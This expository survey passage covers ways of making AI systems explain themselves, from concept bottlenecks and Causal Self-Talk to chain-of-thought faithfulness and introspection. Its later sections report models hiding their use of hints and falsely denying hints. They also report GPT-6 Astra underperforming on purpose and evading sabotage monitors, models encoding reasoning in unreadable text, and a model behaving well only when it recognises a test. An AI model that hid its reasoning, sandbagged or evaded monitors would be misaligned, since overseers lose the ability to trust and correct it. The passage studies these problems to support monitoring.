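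A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523, while a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM scored low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't have to carry extra information. A more direct test is to change the concepts and see how the answer changes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that models with a tighter bottleneck gain more from correct changes and lose more from incorrect ones.

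*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. It relies on post-hoc methods to show this, so some of the mismatch might come from those methods.

Preventing all leakage may also make a model less useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that accuracy can fall substantially when the second stage can use only the concepts. This is likely when the chosen concepts leave out something important. The developer then has to find and label more concepts, accept lower accuracy, or let the model use information that the explanation doesn't show.

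### Networks that point to their own reasons

Searching for the smallest sufficient reason, a set of inputs that guarantees the output, is intractable in general. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* therefore trains the network to propose one. Besides its decision, the network gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and the inputs above a threshold form the reason. During training, the network also runs on a second version of the example, which keeps those inputs and changes the rest. The quantity to minimise is

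L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

L_pred penalises wrong decisions, L_faith penalises changes of decision on the second run, and L_card penalises large reasons. The program can set the remaining inputs to a fixed value, draw them at random, or search for nearby values that change the decision. Training on such mixtures also reduces a problem with many post-hoc tests, which give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on.

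The paper reports concise, faithful reasons, with accuracy comparable to that of standard networks and much less computation than post-hoc search. As a rough illustration, a simple search that tries removing each of 6,400 pixels needs 6,400 runs, or 6.4 seconds at a millisecond each, while the trained network produces its reason and decision in the same run. If the second run during training extended a ten-hour job to twenty hours, the time saved would make up for the extra ten hours after about 5,600 explanations.

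The network can still produce a reason that is too large or not sufficient, since training doesn't remove the difficulty of finding a small, sufficient one. It might also learn a code, such as keeping one pixel in the top left corner for every dog and one in the top right for every cat, then recognising the pattern on the second run. Such a reason would be small, and sufficient when the other pixels are set to a fixed value, but it would contain no information about what dogs or cats look like. Replacing the other pixels with random values would make the code harder to use.

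Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, train a network with the help of an internal critic, a second model that tries to do the same task using the first network's explanations. An explanation of a bird photograph, for example, counts as useful if it helps the critic name the species. Further training then improves the first network's explanations and decisions together. Stammer and colleagues report better performance on new images, less reliance on shortcuts and more faithful explanations. The method needs a second model and may repeat the cycle several times. An explanation can help the critic without describing how the first network decided, so faithfulness still needs a separate test.

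### An agent that reads its own messages

Roy and colleagues applied the idea to a reinforcement learner. They designed their method, Causal Self-Talk, to make an agent's reports causally faithful, meaning that changing a report would change the agent's behaviour to match.

In a task called DaxDucks, the agent moves through a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical duck with one of four invented tags: dax, gavagai, kleeg or plork. An instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" tells the agent which duck earns a reward. The agent can read a tag only by entering the room and facing the duck. When it touches any duck, it returns to the central room and receives a new instruction. There is a 10% chance that the game shuffles the tags. The agent therefore has to remember where each tag is and update its memory when the tags move.

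At each step, a decoder turns the agent's memory mₜ into a message zₜ about where the tags are. In one version, the message gives a room for each of the four tags. In another, it is a sentence that names the room of the tag mentioned in the instruction. The simulator supplies the correct locations for training.

Nothing in the agent reads an ordinary decoder's message, so the obvious remedy is to feed the message back in when the agent updates its memory:

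mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ).

This barely improved causal faithfulness. The message comes from the memory, so it gives the agent little information that isn't already in the memory, and training does little to make f use it.

Causal Self-Talk makes the message necessary by replacing the current memory with an earlier one:

m′ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ′), where t′ < t.

In the experiments, the earlier memory always came from the start of the episode. Suppose the agent has discovered which room contains the gavagai, and a reset then erases this from its memory. The message from just before the reset still contains the location, but the agent can go straight to the right room only if it has learned to use the message.

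Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to recover from a reset.

| Version | What training encourages after a reset | When resets happen |
|---|---|---|
| CST-RL | Earning as much reward as possible | During play, with a 3% chance at each step |
| CST-MR | Rebuilding the memory that the agent would otherwise have had, by reducing ‖m′ₜ₊₁ − mₜ₊₁‖² | At every step of recorded play |
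| CST-PD | Choosing actions with the same probabilities as without the reset | In recorded play, about every 33 steps |

An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so CST-RL interrupts it with about 150 resets. This requires extra play, whereas the other two versions reuse experience the agent has already collected.

At the start of each trial, Roy and colleagues inserted a message that placed the requested tag in a random room, then recorded whether the agent went there next. With messages about all four tags, every version of Causal Self-Talk did much better than either kind of decoder, and CST-RL did best. With sentences, the improvement was large for CST-RL and moderate for CST-PD, while CST-MR either disrupted learning or had no effect. The unaltered messages matched the agents' next moves about as well as those from ordinary decoders. All the agents earned similarly high rewards, so the method seems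 to have interfered little with performance on this easy task.

The messages also let users control the agent. When the game shuffled the tags before every trial, the agent's memory of them was useless, but putting the true locations in the message helped it find the right duck and earn more reward.

### How far the self-talk results go

The test of causal faithfulness works only if the experimenter resets the agent's memory when inserting the message. In ordinary play, the agent also has its memory and may rely on that instead. A message that controls the agent after a reset may therefore have had little influence on the move it is supposed to explain. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their version needs the reset, and suggest that training with more recent memories would help.

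Resetting to the start also requires the message to contain everything the agent needs to know. That is feasible for four tags, but not for an agent driving through a city. If the message leaves something out, the agent has to combine the message with what it already remembers, which these experiments didn't test.

The method is also limited by its need for labels. A simulator can supply the location of every duck, but few real environments have a complete record of the facts an agent might need to know. The messages also cover only beliefs about the world, while a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might have to include goals and plans. Roy and colleagues think the method could be extended to these with suitable training data. For plans, the labels might come from the agent's later moves, as they did in the Sokoban studies.

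CST-RL rewards messages for being useful, and a useful message need not be accurate. In DaxDucks, the most useful message is also an accurate report of where the ducks are. In another task, a message might help a reset agent do better than it would have done without the reset, and so misrepresent what the agent was going to do. CST-PD is less prone to this because it trains the reset agent to imitate its original behaviour.

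Post-hoc probes also do better on causal tests than this comparison suggests. In the Sokoban studies, researchers could often redirect an agent by editing its memory along a probe's direction, without retraining the agent, although some probes gave much less control than others. The main advantage of Causal Self-Talk is that it trains the agent to respond to messages in a vocabulary people chose.

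Training the whole agent took 12 to 48 hours on 16 TPUs (Google's machine-learning processors), or roughly 190 to 770 processor-hours. Roy and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the self-talk.

### Language models with few connections

Researchers can also design a network so that its internals are easier to analyse, without training it to produce explanations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a language model's weights to be zero during training, which left fewer connections to trace.

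The paper compares sparse and ordinary models that predict text about equally well. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in the ordinary models. Removing only a circuit's components severely impaired performance, so the model evidently had no adequate substitute for them like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

The comparison doesn't include how much more computation the sparse models took to train. Ordinary processors save little time by skipping scattered zeros, so a sparse model that needs more weights in total to predict text equally well would take more computation. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore have to accept a less capable model.

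For a model that already exists, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's internal values into the other's. Training also encourages combinations of layers from both models to predict text well. This could let researchers study an ordinary model through the more readable sparse one. They would still need to test any finding on the original, because the two models might reach the same answer in different ways.

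*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can understand single weights. This is difficult in ordinary models, partly because one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. The paper tests a sparse model trained on computer code and a pair of models, one sparse and one ordinary, trained on simple stories. It finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an individual explanation, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

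It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which can inflate the share of weights explained. If 99% of weights were zero and researchers could explain 30% of the rest, they could claim to understand 99.3% of the weights even though 70% of the nonzero weights remained unexplained. The share of nonzero weights explained is more informative. The models are also small by current standards, and Pythia-70m, the pretrained model used for comparison, has only about 70 million weights.

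### Which costs move, and which remain

The designs change when developers have to do the work and how much of it they have to repeat.

| Design | Extra work before or during training | Work that remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Short rules | Preparing meaningful inputs and searching for the rules | Checking the data and the rules |
| Linear model with changing weights | Computing the stability penalty | Naming any concepts that the network learned |
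| Concept bottleneck | Choosing and labelling concepts | Testing for leakage |
| Sufficient reasons | Running each training example twice | Testing whether the reasons hold |
| Causal Self-Talk | Labelling beliefs and training the agent to recover from resets | Testing messages in new situations |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Training under a limit on connections | Finding and interpreting circuits |

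Building explanations into a system doesn't always take more work than adding them after training. A post-hoc probe also needs labelled concepts, and Koh and colleagues used the same labels for their probes and their bottleneck models. The bottleneck models predicted the concepts more accurately, so in this case the labels were more useful during training than after it. Causal Self-Talk also needs the same kind of labels as an ordinary decoder.

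But the developer has to choose the vocabulary early. If doctors later wanted an eleventh concept, labelling it on every X-ray would take about 50 hours at five seconds each, and the developer would have to retrain the model. A probe for the new concept would also need labels, perhaps on fewer images, but it would leave the deployed model unchanged, so a hospital might not have to test the whole system again.

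Any loss of accuracy also affects every decision, including those nobody asks to have explained. The joint bottleneck model's error rate in identifying birds was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, or 24,000 more errors per million photographs. A post-hoc explanation takes time only when someone requests it, and doesn't make the original decision less accurate.

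## Language models that explain themselves in words

A language model can explain itself without any of these special designs, because anyone can ask it for its reasons. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Reasoning models are language models that learned to do this at length through reinforcement learning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose median chains of thought ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, this much reasoning costs about one to four cents, compared with the rough estimate of $1,200 for a satisfying explanation from hand analysis. Written reasons are also in ordinary language, so people who aren't specialists can read them.

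### Why a plausible reason may be false

Suppose a user says she thinks her rash is eczema, and the model agrees because its training favoured agreeing with users. It then writes that dry skin inside the elbows is typical of eczema. If the diagnosis is right and the reason is medically sound, the model gets the same reward as one that worked from the symptoms. The reward depends on the answer and the explanation, not on the computation that produced them, so training does not directly favour the model's actual reason over a plausible one.

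An explanation written after the answer cannot have produced it, but a chain of thought written before the answer might have, because the model's input at each step includes the text it has already written. That input also includes the question, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

### The hint test

Researchers can check for this without looking inside the network:

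1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

The disclosure rate is the number counted in step 4 divided by the number kept in step 3. The researchers know one real cause of the answer, as they do when they plant a shortcut in an image classifier.

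Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they added misleading cues to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that with further reinforcement learning, the models acknowledged hints more often at first, but the rate soon levelled off. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned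 doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates were low, but reasoning models seem to do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that they mention influential cues significantly more often than earlier models, but cautions that this does not make them highly faithful.

Young's tests are much larger. He gave 12 models with publicly available weights 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints were pieces of text, which changed 10,276 answers. The sixth moved the target answer to position A and had little effect. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case. For comparison, he also searched the reasoning for telltale words and had a panel of three other models vote on the cases where the search found nothing.

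| Hint | Answers changed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag attached to the question gives B as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
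| Someone obtained B from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 found disclosure in 69.7% of cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. Larger models did not consistently disclose more often.

The two ways of judging differ most for the professor hint. The word search accepts any chain of thought that contains a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor and then argues for B on other grounds would pass the word search but might fail Claude Sonnet 4's test.

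Differing definitions also make studies hard to compare. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge used a broader definition. The higher rates are therefore not good evidence that models have become more open about their reasons.

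Some answers may also change by chance. Suppose 2% of answers switched to the hinted option for unrelated reasons. In the model that hints influenced least, where 20.2% of answers switched, these would be about a tenth of the switches. A model would then look unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and only those the model first answered correctly.

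Both recent tests use hints that point to wrong answers, so their results may not apply to helpful hints. Young cites an experiment on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer might therefore fail to notice that a model is getting the right answers from a leaked answer key.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought in Young's tests acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also omit it because they are short and usually leave out most of the reasoning.

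Judging all 10,276 cases with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $48.99, or about half a cent each, which is far less than most of the checks described earlier. But this kind of judging works only when somebody has planted the hint and knows what the reasoning should mention.

### Omissions and false statements

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Many parts of a network work at once, so any short account in words must leave things out. They gave hints to three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hints. They then applied other tests to the same chains of thought.

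One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings tested, and in up to 60% for one model. Another test adjusts the model's weights until it has unlearned the content of a single reasoning step, then checks whether its direct answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that the researchers could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer.

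They also sampled 128 responses to each question to see whether the model would mention the hint in some of them. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. With the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra samples made little difference.

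A model can score high on this measure even if its individual explanations are poor. If only 16 of 128 responses mention the hint, a random sample of 16 responses still has about a 90% chance of including at least one that does, but a user who reads a single response has a seven in eight chance of seeing no mention of it.

Zaman and Srivastava also report that a hint can act through a chain of thought that never mentions it. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write only the arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to answer B. The text would be part of the cause of the answer, but it would not show why the arguments were one-sided. Whether we call that omission unfaithful or incomplete, someone who wants to know if the model defers to professors needs the missing information.

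Some explanations are plainly false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using those hints. The paper also cites work that found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints.

### Problems that need written reasoning

A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything, because there is nothing to work out. In a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results and read them back, because the network has a fixed number of layers.

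Suppose a model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in writing, and a researcher changes "21" to "22" in its first step. If the model then answers 51, it is relying on the text. If it still answers 49, it either noticed the error or worked out the answer some other way. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made changes of this kind to the reasoning of Claude models. According to Young, how much the text influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks.

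A large model can do a sum this short without writing out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, traced the sum inside Claude Opus 4.5 as the model answered directly. The values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers. They also suppressed a set of representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for internal reasoning. Its performance on school maths problems held up much better when it wrote out the steps than when it answered at once, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the suppressed representations.

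*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar evidence that answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems require more computation, and when the model has been specially trained to reason. Larger models without such training tend to answer without relying on what they write. So a chain of thought is probably a better guide to how a model solved a hard problem than to why it favoured one job applicant over another.

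But even text that a model depends on may not mean what it appears to mean. Young cites an experiment in which models learned to encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text that human readers could not interpret.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Developers also use chains of thought to watch for misbehaviour. The text can leave out part of the computation as long as it contains enough evidence for a monitor, usually another language model, to notice a problem. Monitorability is the degree to which the text provides this evidence.

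GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

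OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. However, monitorability also fell on OpenAI's standard tests, according to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that it fell at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

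One way to protect monitorability is to control what training rewards. If an automated grader read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning and penalised any mention of cheating, the model could improve its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less often. OpenAI therefore withholds the chain of thought from automated graders. This removes a direct incentive to hide misbehaviour. However, the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training one may still change the other.

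The design of the network may also matter. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) discusses Astra's use of looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing the next token. This allows more computation between written words, so the model may need to write down less of its reasoning. The safety experts in the article were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further until the reasoning became completely opaque.

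OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, such as a web browser, and says this takes significant computing power. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

### Training a model to describe its own workings

If ordinary training doesn't reward true explanations, developers could train for them directly, but they would need to know what the true explanations are. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained them from post-hoc methods. They trained models to answer three kinds of question:

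- What does this internal feature respond to? The answers came from existing labels for sparse autoencoder features.
- How would the output change if we replaced this internal value? For example, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of", copied in a value from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy.
- How would the answer change without this hint? The researchers removed the hint and ran the model again.

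Researchers trained one copy of the model to answer the questions and left the original unchanged. They also trained a different model to answer the same questions, to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The table shows how often the explanation exactly matched the true result when the model being explained was Qwen3-8B.

| Question | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
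|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an internal value | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference, and the model explained itself better than the other model did. Without training, Qwen3-8B said for only 8.6% of the questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it changed the answer about half the time.

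The results for feature labels suggest that the advantage comes from having internal values similar to those of the model being explained, so close relatives of that model can have it too. A language model rated how closely each description matched the existing label, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 on the same features. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after extra training to align its internal values with the smaller model's.

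Self-description could reduce labelling work. With labels for 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for matching labels. At the three minutes per label assumed earlier, labelling those features by hand across 31 layers (about 32,000 labels) would take 1,600 hours, compared with about 200,000 hours for every feature.

A trained explainer saves less computation on the other two questions. Someone who wants to know whether a hint affected an answer can delete the hint and run the model again. This takes about as much computation as asking the explainer, and the result is certain, whereas the explainer was wrong about one time in six. The explainer also learns any errors in its training targets, and Li and colleagues note that the feature labels contain mistakes. They say that people must check self-descriptions with more rigorous methods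 when the stakes are high.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

Li and colleagues' models had been trained to answer questions about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether ordinary Claude models can report on their internal states. A plausible report could easily be a guess, so he changed the internal state and checked whether the report changed with it.

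To represent a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Adding these values can make a model say the word even if it has detected nothing, so he counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word.

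Claude Opus 4.1 detected and identified the injected thought in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions. These results are good evidence that some of its reports depend on the internal state they describe. When the question did not explain that someone might inject a thought, the model seemed to notice the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

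Even a correct report can include invented details. In one example, the model described an injected thought as "overly intense", which may have been an embellishment. In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey had also injected "bread" into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. That claim depended on a real internal state, but the model also made up a reason for using the word.

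*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that this ability comes mainly from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing internal directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a specially trained direction improved it by about 75%. Models may therefore be able to report more than they normally do.

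### Which internal contents a model can put into words

A model can report only what is available to the parts of the network that produce speech. To find out what that includes, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer.

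Here h_layer and h_final are the activations in the two layers. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then by the model's output weights gives each word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the activations would make the model more likely, on average, to output now or later. Only about 25 such words were strongly active at a time, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

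This small part disproportionately influences what models report. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split its representation of each item into a part made up of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but replacing it with the word part of another item brought that item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

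The model also uses the same directions in reasoning that it never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Other processing doesn't depend on these directions. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it evidently used different representations to report the language and to write in it.

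Asking a question can also change what a model can report. When the model continued a text with short lines, it broke its lines at about the right length, but no line length appeared among the active words. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. A correct answer may therefore come from processing that the question triggered, so it isn't necessarily evidence of how the model behaved before anyone asked.

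The method can reveal information that does not appear in a model's output. In a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the active words included "reward" and "bias". In some safety evaluations, they included "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had identified the situation as a test. Suppressing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. A developer who read only the written reasoning could have assumed that the model would behave equally well outside the test.

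This check needs access to the model's internal values but no dictionary of features, so it avoids one of the larger tasks in building attribution graphs. It is still a post-hoc method with its own errors. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model can report.
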